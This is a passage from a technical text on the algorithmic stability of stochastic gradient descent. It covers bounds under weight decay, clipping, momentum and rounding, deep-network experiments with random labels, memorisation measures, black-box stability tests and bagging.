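Stopping early also limits the algorithm's sensitivity to its training set, in much the same way as a penalty. The stability bound for the average, L²ηT/n, equals the bound for the minimiser with penalty λ‖w‖² when λ = 1/(ηT). The recommended values are also close. In the example above, 1/(ηT) is about 0.014, and the earlier rule for λ gives 0.01. Using a strong penalty and also stopping early therefore limits this sensitivity twice.

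More broadly, Hardt and colleagues conclude from their bounds that it may make sense to focus on minimising training time. They also suggest trying many settings and keeping the one that reaches the lowest training error most quickly. The convex bound supports this only among runs with the same learning rate, because a run with ten times the learning rate and a tenth of the steps has the same β. As they point out, justifying the heuristic would also require showing that slow training generalises worse, which an upper bound can't do.

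### Weight decay, clipping, dropout and averaging

Several common additions to SGD change one factor in the bound 2L²ηT/n.

| Addition | Bound on β after T steps |
|---|---|
| None | 2L²ηT/n |
| Averaging the iterates | L²ηT/n |
| Weight decay λ | the smaller of 2L²ηT/n and L²/(λn) |
| Clipping gradients at length c | 2LcηT/n |
| Dropout with factor s | 2sL²ηT/n |

Weight decay multiplies w by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, which is equivalent to adding the penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss. It makes β level off, but only after about 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, that is 50,000 steps, or five passes over 10,000 examples. Weight decay therefore makes little difference to the bound after one pass, but after 100 passes the bound is 0.01 with it and 0.2 without it.

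Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than c, so c replaces L in the limit on how far a step can move the parameters. Hardt and colleagues replace L with the smaller value throughout, but one of the two factors of L converts the distance between parameters into a change in test loss, and clipping during training doesn't affect that factor.

Clipping can also undermine the other half of the proof. For example, suppose two runs on the loss w₁²/2 + 50w₂², which has H = 100, are at (10, 1) and (1, 0). An ordinary step with η = 0.01 brings them closer together. If the gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1, the same step increases their distance from 9.055 to 9.063. This can't happen with linear predictors, where every gradient for a given example points along the same line.

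Hardt and colleagues analyse a simplified version of dropout that sets a random part of the gradient to zero, reducing its expected length to a fraction s. If each coordinate survives with probability 1/2, the expected squared length halves, so s can be as high as 0.71. Most software doubles the surviving values to compensate. The expected length can then be up to 1.41 times the original, and the bound gets worse. This argument is therefore weak evidence that dropout improves stability in convex problems.

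The proof also holds if each step is followed by any operation that never moves two points further apart, such as soft-thresholding. SGD with soft-thresholding is a standard way to fit the Lasso, and it satisfies the 2L²ηT/n bound when the loss is smooth with bounded slope. The early-stopped solution therefore has a stability guarantee that the exact Lasso minimiser lacks.

### Losses with kinks

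The argument about shared examples requires a smooth loss. For example, with the loss |w| and η = 0.01, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 step across zero to −0.009 and 0.009, and the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much this can add up to. Convexity still guarantees that g·v is not negative, and g has length at most 2L. A step on a shared example therefore adds at most 4η²L² to the squared distance, and T such steps can push the runs apart by 2ηL√T. Including the steps on different examples, they obtain

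β ≤ 4L²(η√T + ηT/n).

They also constructed losses for which the distance between the runs is of this order, given enough parameters. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and one pass over 10,000 examples, the bound is about 4, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss. Reducing the excess risk to order 1/√n by this route takes about n² steps of SGD with a tiny learning rate. For 10,000 examples, that means 10,000 passes with η = 0.00000025, which gives a bound of about 0.04.

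For a single pass this pessimism is misplaced, because Nemirovski and Yudin's argument doesn't require smoothness and still guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01. From the second pass on, the danger is real. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that the worst-case excess risk is then of order

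1/(ηT) + η√T

for anything from two to n passes. With η = 1/√n, the usual choice for one pass, the second term no longer shrinks as n grows. The best learning rate for this expression is of order T^(−3/4) and leaves an excess risk of order T^(−1/4), so SGD again needs about n² steps to match what a single pass achieves.

In this construction, SGD stays almost at its starting point during the first pass, but tiny changes in the parameters record which examples it has processed. During the second pass, the gradients depend on this record and move the parameters in a direction that adds no loss on any training example but adds loss on half of all new ones. The construction needs more than 500 parameters per training example. The constant in the main lemma is only about 1/24,000, so the theorem describes how overfitting scales but doesn't predict a large loss at realistic sample sizes.

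Vansover-Hager and colleagues also showed that after one pass, the empirical risk can be far above its minimum even though the risk is close to the best possible. The generalisation gap is then large and negative, so we cannot explain the success of one pass by showing that the gap is small.

For the hinge loss, a simple remedy is to replace the kink with a piece of parabola of width r. This changes the loss by at most r/2 and gives H = 1/r for inputs of length at most 1. The one-pass learning rate from the table, 0.0058, then requires only r ≥ 0.0029, so changing the loss by about 0.0015 is enough for the smooth bound to hold for any number of passes.

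Another approach is to weaken the definition of stability. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) introduced on-average model stability, which averages the squared distance between the two parameter vectors over random datasets and over the position of the replaced example. The resulting bounds don't need a limit on the gradient, so they cover the squared error. They also extend to the hinge loss, and they become smaller when the risks along the training path are small. A user whose model fits the data well can therefore use a larger ηT than the worst-case formula suggests.

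### Full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over all n examples at every step. For smooth convex losses it has the same stability bound as SGD, 2L²ηT/n, because the example that differs between the two training sets contributes 1/n of every step instead of all of one step in n. Since the steps have no sampling noise, the learning rate can be much larger. With L = D = H = 1 and n = 10,000, 50 steps with η = 1 guarantee an expected excess risk of at most 0.02. But each step requires 10,000 gradients, so the run computes as many gradients as 50 passes of SGD. Hardt and colleagues estimate that reaching an excess risk of order 1/√n takes about n^1.5 gradient computations with full batches and n with SGD.

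When the loss has kinks, full-batch training lacks the protection against overfitting that SGD has during its first pass, because even the first full-batch step depends on every example. Earlier work that Vansover-Hager and colleagues review shows that full-batch training can overfit by order η√T from that step on. For the original hinge loss, one pass of SGD is therefore safer and takes less computation than n full-batch steps with the same learning rate.

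### Momentum

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, m ← θm + ∇ℓ(w, z), and moves by w ← w − ηm. A common value of θ is 0.9. Hardt and colleagues left open how momentum affects stability, but suspected that it might speed up training and harm generalisation. One later guarantee, for strongly convex losses, held only for very small θ, below roughly 0.00003 with typical settings for 10,000 examples and ten passes.

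Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved a bound for every fixed θ from 0 up to but not including 1. It requires a smooth, convex, non-negative loss, but no limit on the gradient. It concerns on-average model stability, and the learning rate must satisfy

η ≤ (1 − θ)² / (H(1 + θ)(3 − θ)).

At θ = 0.9 this is 0.0025/H, compared with 0.33/H without momentum. They conclude that momentum increases the distance between the runs by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − θ)^1.5, which is about 32 for θ = 0.9.

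Much of that factor comes from the larger steps. If the gradient stays the same, momentum eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − θ) per step, which is ten times η for θ = 0.9. It is therefore fairer to divide η by ten when adding momentum. If the training losses are the same, the bound on the distance is then 2.6 times as large with momentum as without it after ten passes, and only 1.3 times as large after a hundred. With η scaled this way and at least about n/(1 − θ) steps, the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, as for ordinary SGD. The result gives no reason to avoid momentum if η is reduced in proportion to 1 − θ, but it doesn't show that momentum improves the risk.

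The guarantee does not extend to every form of momentum. Nesterov's method computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current parameters. Amit Attia and Tomer Koren found a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability parameter of full-batch Nesterov's method, with momentum that rises towards 1 during training, grows exponentially with the number of steps. For strongly convex losses, Li and Daescu (2026) propose using a computer program to check particular settings of Nesterov's method in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*. The program searches for a weighted combination of the differences in parameters and velocity that provably shrinks at every shared step.

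### Rounding in fixed-point arithmetic

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) studies what happens when every parameter must be a multiple of some spacing Δ and training rounds each update to that grid. It assumes that the losses are convex and Lipschitz and, for most of the upper bounds, also smooth.

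Full-batch training with ordinary rounding can lose its stability completely. Suppose the loss is −zw, each z is 0 or 1, and the learning rate η and rounding interval Δ are both 0.001. With 5,000 ones among 10,000 examples, each update is 0.0005, a tie that rounds to 0, so w never moves. With 5,001 ones, each update rounds up to 0.001. After 1,000 steps, w is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, whereas without rounding the two would differ by 0.0001. More data does not improve the worst case, because some dataset of any size is at the rounding threshold. A random dataset is this close to the threshold only with probability of order 1/√n, so the expected generalisation gap still shrinks with n, but as T/√n instead of T/n.

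With a single parameter, SGD avoids this failure, and its stability is at most (2ηL + Δ)LT/n, close to the usual bound. With two or more parameters, rounding can push the runs apart even when they use the same example, and β can grow as T²/n during the first pass.

Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. It restores a bound for full-batch training that shrinks as n grows, but the bounds now depend on the number of parameters d. For SGD, Shin and Park bound the expected distance between the runs by

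8ηLT/n + min(1, T/n)·√(2ΔηL√d·T).

For one pass with η = 0.0058, L = 1, 10,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, the first term is 0.046. The second term is 0.42 with 16 binary digits after the point, and falls below the first only with 23 or more digits.

A coarse grid also conflicts with the advice to use smaller steps for more passes. If Δ = 1/512, rounding to the nearest grid point turns every update smaller than 1/1024 into zero. With L = 1 and the ten-pass learning rate of 0.00069, every update is below that threshold, so the parameters stay at their starting values and training is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Much low-precision training avoids these problems by updating a high-precision copy of the parameters. The results matter most for devices that store and update only the rounded values. For those devices, they support using SGD rather than full batches, and a grid much finer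 than the learning rate.

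## What stability theory says about deep networks

The convex stability proof for SGD relies on the fact that a step on an example that both runs share never pushes them apart. This is false for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights. Suppose the loss on some example looks like −Hw²/2 near w = 0, the top of a hill. A gradient step multiplies w by 1 + ηH, so two runs on opposite sides of the top move away from each other even though they use the same example.

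If a loss is H-smooth, its gradients at two points differ by at most H times the distance between them. So when two training runs take a step on the same example with learning rate η, the distance between their parameters is multiplied by at most 1 + ηH. These factors compound: with H = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 such steps could multiply the distance by about 10⁴³, and a bound that allows for this is useless.

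### A bound for shrinking learning rates

Hardt and colleagues limited the growth by shrinking the learning rate so that ηₜ ≤ c/t at step t. The rates between step t and step T then add up to about c ln(T/t), so the shared steps in that range multiply a distance by at most about (T/t)^(Hc) in total.

They also used the fact that SGD often runs for a long time before it meets the changed example. Until then the two runs are identical. The chance that SGD draws that example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it does, the proof gives up and counts the difference in loss as 1, the largest possible value for a loss between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, the distance is still zero at step t₀, when the learning rate is already small. Each later step t adds at most 2cL/(tn) to the distance on average, and the steps after it stretch this by up to (T/t)^(Hc). Adding everything up and multiplying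 by L gives, with n − 1 rounded to n,

β ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(Hn)) (T/t₀)^(Hc).

The step t₀ appears only in the proof, so we can choose it freely. A later t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best choice gives

β ≤ ((1 + 1/(Hc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(Hc+1)) · T^(1 − 1/(Hc+1)).

The bound is therefore of order T^(1−1/(Hc+1))/n. For 10,000 examples and L = c = H = 1, the bound is 0.028 after one pass and 0.28 after a hundred. With H = 10, it is 0.51 after one pass and 4.1 after ten. The last value is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

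Weight decay helps in principle because it replaces H with H − 2λ, but at a typical λ such as 0.0005 the change is negligible unless the loss is almost flat.

Full-batch gradient descent lacks this protection because every step uses every example. If it starts exactly at the top of a hill between two valleys of the loss, changing one example can tip the average gradient left or right, so that the runs with and without the change end in different valleys. With SGD, both runs have usually left the hilltop in the same direction before they use the changed example. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for the full-batch method on non-convex losses.

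The theorem's weak point is the learning rate c/t, which hardly anyone uses. A rate that starts at 0.1 has fallen to 0.00001 by step 10,000. The rates up to that point add up to about 0.98, and doubling this sum takes more than 100 million steps. Since the weights can travel no further than L times the sum, training nearly stops. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares schedules on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Rates proportional to 1/√t trained the network faster than rates proportional to 1/t and gave higher test accuracy.

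### Paired runs on real networks

The theorem describes the worst case, so Hardt and colleagues also measured what happens in ordinary training. They removed a random example from a training set, then made a copy of the remaining set in which that example replaced another one. They trained the same network on both sets with the same random seed. Every 100 updates they recorded the distance between the two networks' weights, and after each pass through the data they recorded the training and test errors.

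The networks were standard for 2016: small convolutional networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for CIFAR-10, the larger AlexNet for the ImageNet photographs, and a two-layer recurrent network for the 929,000 training words of the Penn Treebank. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with constant learning rates and without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, to isolate the effect of training time. Its test error still fell below 20%.

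Halving the learning rate roughly halved the generalisation gap, whether measured by classification error or by the training loss, and the effect was clearest on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, model size mattered much less than the learning rate. The distance between paired networks grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. When the researchers placed the changed example at the start of each pass, the weights of the paired AlexNets drifted apart considerably faster than when it came at the end, so the long wait before the changed example does matter in practice.

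These results support the mechanism in the proof more than the bound, because a random replacement shows a typical change rather than the worst-case change that β describes. The smaller gap at half the learning rate does not imply a lower test error, since after the same number of passes the parameters have moved less and the model has usually fitted the training data less well.

### Networks that fit random labels

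Later in 2016, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, two of the three people behind this work, helped produce the best-known evidence against it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy with both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78%, about chance level, with the random ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels without retuning.

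Uniform stability covers every possible dataset, including those with random labels, so the same β bounds the expected generalization gap for both random and true labels. The gap with random labels was about 0.90, so for the 0-1 loss, averaged over the randomness of training, β must be at least about 0.90 at these settings. Uniform stability therefore can't give a bound below about 0.90 for the true labels, where the gap was 0.14. A sharper proof would not help, because the true value of β is too large.

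The experiment is consistent with the 2016 theorem, which applies to short runs with quickly shrinking learning rates, because Zhang and colleagues observed that fitting random labels took several passes over the data. They ruled out uniform stability as an explanation of why ordinary training, with many passes, works so well. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) draws the same conclusion and suggests that a weaker, data-dependent notion of stability might still explain it.

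Weight decay does not make the explanation hold either. Adding it when training Inception on the true labels, without data augmentation, raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

### Stability that depends on the data

The most direct reply is to average over datasets instead of taking the worst one. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used a close relative of average replace-one stability that takes the worst position i but averages over everything else. For learning rates c/t and a loss between 0 and 1, they proved a bound of

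((1 + 1/(cγ))/n) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (T · E R(A(S)))^(cγ/(1+cγ)).

This bound has the same form as the 2016 bound, with two changes. First, γ replaces H. Up to logarithmic factors, γ is never larger than H, and it is small if the loss has little curvature at the starting weights, the starting risk is low and the gradients are not too noisy. Second, the bound includes the risk of the trained network, so it now depends on the labels. If cγ = 1 and all else is equal, a risk of 0.90 gives a bound about 2.5 times as large as a risk of 0.14 does.

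That dependence is real but weak compared with the sixfold difference between the measured gaps. The proof also covers only a single pass through the data. The random-label problem arises over many passes, so the proof doesn't apply to the case that prompted the reply.

Kuzborskij and Lampert tested the bound on a network with 18,000 weights trained on MNIST. It was roughly ten times tighter than the 2016 bound, and tighter still when training started from partly trained weights. But these results are estimates rather than guarantees, because the experiments used c = 0.001 and the theorem requires c to be at most 1/H, which is about 0.0006 with their own estimate of H = 1,692. The theorem also has a second condition, which is far stricter.

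Initialisation is also a hyper-parameter when someone chooses it. Given several random starting points or pretrained networks, the theory supports choosing the one with the lowest risk and the least curvature on the new task. Both can be estimated from the training data with little computation, and comparing K candidates adds only an error that grows with log K. For convex losses, the rule is simply to start from the candidate with the lowest empirical risk. This seems a sensible way to choose among pretrained networks, though people would look for low initial loss even without the theorem.

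### When accuracy requires memorising

Random labels show that deep networks can be unstable. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on many natural datasets they have to be. He defined the memorisation score of a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) as

P(A(S) predicts yᵢ at xᵢ) − P(A(S∖i) predicts yᵢ at xᵢ),

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because it trained on it.

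The score measures instability at a training point. With the 0-1 loss, it is exactly how much the expected loss at zᵢ rises when we delete zᵢ from the training set, which is the quantity inside the definition of pointwise hypothesis stability. Averaged over the examples and over training sets, the score equals the expected generalisation gap (strictly, with the risk taken after training on n − 1 examples). So for the Inception network on CIFAR-10, the average score must have been about 0.14 with the true labels and 0.90 with the random ones.

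Feldman argues that such scores can be necessary because data have a long tail. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many kinds of picture, most of them rare, and a training set contains many of these kinds exactly once. Some have a frequency of about 1/n and will turn up again in new data, while others are so rare that they practically never will. The two sorts can't be distinguished from a single example, so a learner has to memorise both to classify the first sort correctly.

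One of his examples makes the extra error easy to calculate. Half of all new data comes from n/2 kinds, each with probability 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 kinds, each with probability 1/n². A separate coin flip sets each kind's label to 0 or 1, so the labels of other kinds don't help predict it. The table compares two learners for large n, both of which guess on kinds that are not in the training set.

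| Learner | Training error | Risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises every training label | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Also guesses on kinds seen only once | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The learner with the smaller gap, and so the lower average memorisation score, is less accurate. Feldman pointed out that a stability bound which doesn't use the true frequencies must hold even if every kind seen once is of the rarer sort, where memorising brings no benefit. Choosing settings to minimise such a bound will therefore leave all of these examples unfitted.

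For general frequencies, he proved that if a learner doesn't fit an example that is the only one of its kind in the training set, its expected error rises by at least τ, the average frequency of such a kind. With n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has frequency proportional to 1/i), τ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. If few kinds have a frequency near 1/n, τ is tiny and stability barely reduces accuracy.

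The theorem assumes that fitting an example also changes the predictions for others of its kind. Nearest-neighbour rules behave this way when the kinds form separate clusters, and Feldman proved it for some high-dimensional linear classifiers, but for deep networks the assumption is only plausible. His indirect evidence came from differentially private training, which forces the algorithm to be stable. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had reported that privately trained models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The same models reached 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. The noise that privacy requires may account for some of that loss.

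Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang followed up in 2020 with experiments on image classifiers. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), these experiments confirmed the theory, but its relevance to more typical datasets is unclear. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) then reported what it describes as the first test on language tasks. It approximated the effect of deleting each example to avoid retraining the model every time.

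### Measuring memorisation in language models

A language model produces text instead of one label, so researchers replace the probability of a correct label with a measure of how well the model predicts a passage. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the usual definition, which comes from Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2023). Each model is trained on a random subset of the data. The counterfactual memorisation of a passage is the average performance on that passage of the models trained with it, minus the average performance of the models trained without it.

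Random subsets save much computing because every model provides information about every passage. With 100 models trained on random halves, each passage is in the training data of about 50. If performance is scored as right or wrong, the standard error of a score is then at most about 0.1. However, leaving out half the data changes what the score measures, because it also removes many passages similar to the one in question. The scores can therefore be higher than if only that passage were missing.

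Training a large model a hundred times is still impractical. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on limiting the memorisation of private text, shows that two training runs are enough for an unbiased estimate. One model trains on a random half of the data and the other serves as the reference. The estimate for any one passage is noisy because it depends on the random split and on the randomness in both runs, so it is better suited to averages over many passages. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an approximation that requires no retraining, comparing the model's loss on a training string with its loss on unseen strings of similar frequency. It also measures memorisation after each pass, which shows how the instability builds up with training time.

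This instability is clearly harmful when the training data is private, but it may help accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

### Larger learning rates and whole training runs

Researchers have recently tried to prove stability under conditions closer to real training. Some results allow constant learning rates by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid an assumption so close to convexity, so they used homogeneity instead, which means that multiplying all the weights by a > 0 multiplies the output by aᵏ, for some fixed degree k. Networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms have this property,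 and normalising some layers lowers the degree.

For a homogeneous classifier, only the direction of the weight vector affects the predicted label, so Ma and colleagues followed only the direction w/‖w‖. A step with learning rate η moves the direction as if the learning rate were η‖w‖^(k−2), which is η‖w‖ for k = 3. In their setting the weights shrink during training roughly as 1/√t, so a learning rate of order 1/√t has the effect of a rate of order 1/t. The 2016 argument then applies to the direction and gives a bound of the same form, for any number of passes.

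The theorem shows that a practical schedule can change the direction of the weights as slowly as a much more cautious one. It does not show that networks stay stable when the direction changes quickly. Its conditions are also restrictive. The loss must be max(0, −y·f(x)), which is zero for every correct answer, however low the confidence. The training loss, measured at weights of length 1, must never fall below half the lowest achievable risk, and that risk has to be positive because of noisy labels. This excludes networks that fit all their training labels, which is the case that made deep learning puzzling.

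Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, studied very wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values. Such a network is almost linear in its weights, and the stability bound improves as the network gets wider. Stochastic Gauss–Newton uses curvature to adjust each step, with a damping factor that trades training speed against stability.

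All these bounds concern the weights at one chosen step. In *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) instead bounded the largest generalization gap at any point in a training run. Such a bound suits early stopping because it holds wherever the user stops, even if the choice depends on the data.

An algorithm is stable in this sense if, when it is trained on two datasets that differ in J examples, every point on one run has a counterpart on the other whose loss differs by at most βJ on average. The proof swaps J examples at once, which adds about βJ to the bound, and then treats them as fresh data, which adds a sampling error of order 1/√J. Balancing the two terms gives a bound of order β^(1/3), multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the geometric complexity of the run.

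Because of the cube root, β must be as small as 0.001 to bring β^(1/3) down to 0.1. For smooth convex losses with a constant learning rate, the proven bound on β for a whole run is of order T²/n. For non-convex losses, the result still requires learning rates of c/t. In the paper's experiments, the estimated β fell as the training set grew, which is encouraging but doesn't remove that restriction.

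### Stability does not favour the right predictor

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that proving a small β for a realistic deep network would still leave the success of deep learning unexplained. The definition of stability gives no reason to expect one kind of predictor to fit real-world data better than another, so a small generalization gap may come with a high training error.

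Two learning algorithms can have the same uniform stability β even if only one of them is useful. We can build a second algorithm from any algorithm for yes-or-no labels, using a fixed rule g that marks some inputs. The second algorithm flips the labels of all marked inputs, trains the first algorithm on the result, and then flips the predictions on marked inputs. It makes mistakes exactly where the first algorithm would have made them on the flipped labels, so its uniform stability is the same. But if g marks inputs at random, the flips turn real labels into random ones, and the second algorithm does no better than chance on new data.

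Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that an explanation must include which predictors a method prefers, and they propose a preference for those that short computer programs can produce. They acknowledge that whether practical training has such a preference is still open. Their criticism of stability holds either way, but it is limited because the theory addresses only the generalization gap, and the user can observe the training error. The criticism does rule out choosing an architecture by its stability alone.

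### Choosing the settings that train fastest

The rule that Hardt and colleagues suggested, keeping the settings that reach a low training error soonest, has even less support for deep networks than for convex problems. The bound depends on more than the number of steps, and a change that speeds up training can increase the bound overall. With 10,000 examples and L = H = 1, a run with c = 1 and 10,000 steps has a bound of 0.028. If raising c to 5 reached the same training error in 1,000 steps, the bound would rise to 0.056.

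The random-label experiments test this idea, though they were designed for another purpose. If training time were a good guide to the generalization gap, fitting random labels should take far longer than fitting real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that it took longer by only a small constant factor, while the gap grew from 14 to 90 percentage points. Training time therefore rose with the gap but was a poor guide to its size.

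The schedules that Ma and colleagues compared are more like the choices people face in practice, and the rule would have worked there, since the faster schedule also had the higher test accuracy. This is probably because the 1/t schedule barely trained the network, not because it was less stable. Feldman's example suggests another way the rule could fail. A lookup table is the fastest learner of all, but it only memorises. Among settings that all fit the training data, the fastest might likewise memorise without learning anything about similar inputs.

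It is therefore reasonable to use training speed to discard settings that are too slow to be worth finishing. For the remaining settings, a modest set of held-out examples measures the risk directly, which training speed does not.

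## Testing for stability and creating it by averaging

Many learning algorithms, including deep networks, are too complicated for a useful stability proof. Anyone who has the software can still retrain it on slightly different data and measure how much the predictions change. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved that such experiments can't certify stability unless the tester has far more data than the algorithm will train on. Averaging many runs on random parts of the data, however, guarantees a form of stability for any algorithm with bounded predictions, so no test is needed.

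### What a black-box test can certify

For a given data distribution and training set size n, Kim and Barber call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if deleting one training example changes the prediction at a new input by more than ε with probability at most δ. This is close to hypothesis stability, but it concerns predictions instead of losses.

The tester has N labelled examples and perhaps U unlabelled ones. They may run the algorithm as often as they like, on real, resampled or invented data, and plan each run in the light of earlier results. They may not read the code. At the end they either issue a certificate of stability or don't. The test is valid at level α if, for every algorithm and distribution that are not (ε, δ)-stable, it issues a certificate with probability at most α. (Here α is an error rate, not argument stability.)

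Let δ* be the true probability that a deletion changes the prediction by more than ε. If the algorithm is stable, so that δ* ≤ δ, any valid test certifies it with probability at most

α · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

where κ is the smaller of N/n and (N + U)/(n + 1). Roughly, κ is the number of separate training sets that the data could fill.

If α = δ = 0.1 and an algorithm's predictions never change (δ* = 0), the chance of certifying it as stable is at most 0.11 when κ = 1, hardly more than the 0.1 allowed for an unstable algorithm. This upper bound rises to 0.29 at κ = 10 and 0.82 at κ = 20, and it no longer restricts the test once κ reaches about 22. Reaching that point with training sets of 10,000 examples takes about 220,000 labelled examples, or about 2.3 million if δ = 0.01.

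The proof makes an algorithm unstable in a way that the tester is unlikely to detect. If labels are real numbers, there is always some value that the tester has no chance of trying. The proof changes the distribution so that this value appears about once in 95,000 examples, and changes the algorithm so that its predictions vary wildly whenever a training set of size n contains the value. With n = 10,000, slightly more than 10% of training sets contain it, so the altered algorithm is not stable. But a tester with 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of never seeing the value, in which case every run looks the same as it did before the changes. A valid test certifies the altered algorithm at most 10% of the time, so it can certify the original at most 0.1/0.9 = 11% of the time.

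When κ is a whole number, a simple test already reaches the limit in this example, so more elaborate resampling cannot improve on it. The test splits the data into κ separate training sets, trains on each with and without its last example, and counts how often the prediction at a fresh input moves by more than ε. Knowing that the algorithm always returns a linear predictor helps little, because the training procedure can still contain a rare trigger. Kim and Barber also showed that finding a valid upper confidence bound on δ* is just as hard as testing.

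How discouraging this is depends on n. Someone with 100,000 examples can learn a lot about how an algorithm behaves on training sets of 1,000. But people usually want to train the final model on all their data, which makes κ = 1.

The hidden-value argument fails if inputs and labels can take only a few values, because the tester can try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the theorem to any kind of data and to testers with limited computation. Let Q be the total number of training examples that the tester can feed to the algorithm over all runs, and let ρ = (1 − δ*)/(1 − δ). The chance of a certificate is at most the smallest of

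- αρ^(Q/n),
- αρ^(N/n) / (1 − Q/K), where K is the number of possible labels,
- αρ^((N+U)/n) / (1 − Q/J), where J is the number of possible inputs (and ρ has δ + 1/n in place of δ).

The limits involving K and J apply only while Q is smaller than K or J. For yes-or-no labels, K = 2, so the limit from the labels no longer applies once Q reaches 2. The limit from the inputs usually remains, because J is often enormous. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, J is about 10²³⁶, which is effectively infinite. Luo and Barber conclude that with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that is valid for every algorithm.

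The limit αρ^(Q/n) holds however much data there is, because an algorithm might be unstable only for certain random seeds. In the example above, a certificate of stability requires at least 22 full-size training runs. That requirement alone rules out a certificate for a model that takes months to train.

### Measuring stability on one dataset

One can still measure stability on a given dataset by fixing a test input, retraining without each training example in turn, and recording how often the prediction moves by more than ε. The result applies only to that dataset.

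In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) measured how much deleting training examples changed the predictions of logistic regression with very weak regularisation, using simulated data with 200 features. Many deletions changed the prediction a lot when there were 500 examples, but the algorithm was quite stable with 1,000. A user who found many large changes would have good reason to regularise more strongly or collect more data.

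With a larger dataset, a random sample of deletions is enough. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, trained classifiers to assign one of five causes of death from interviews with relatives. They tried 500 of the 6,115 possible deletions and checked the predicted cause for 1,726 other people. For a decision tree, a deletion changed 0.2% of the predictions on average, while resampling the whole training set with replacement changed 31.7%. Someone who expects next year's data to differ in many examples should therefore measure the effect of changing many examples at once.

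Measurements like these can expose instability and help compare settings. They can't rule out a rare trigger, but few people have reason to suspect their software contains one.

### Why averaging creates stability

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains a base algorithm on many random subsamples of the data, called bags, and averages the predictions. Random forests, a well-known example, use decision trees as the base algorithm. In subbagging, each bag contains a fraction p of the n training examples, drawn without replacement.

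Suppose the base algorithm's predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the ensemble averages over all possible bags. Soloff and colleagues proved that for every training set and every test input, the share of examples whose deletion moves the prediction by more than ε is at most δ whenever

δε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

The right-hand side also bounds the mean-square change, averaged over all n possible deletions. With 10,000 examples and bags of half the data, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.005, and at most 1% of the examples can move the prediction by more than 0.05.

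The base algorithm may be as erratic as we like, and the data need not be independent. To see why, fix the training set and the test input, so that only the choice of bag is random. Let g be the prediction from a random bag, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the bag omits example i and 0 otherwise. Without example i, the ensemble is just the average over the bags that omit it, so deleting the example changes the prediction by

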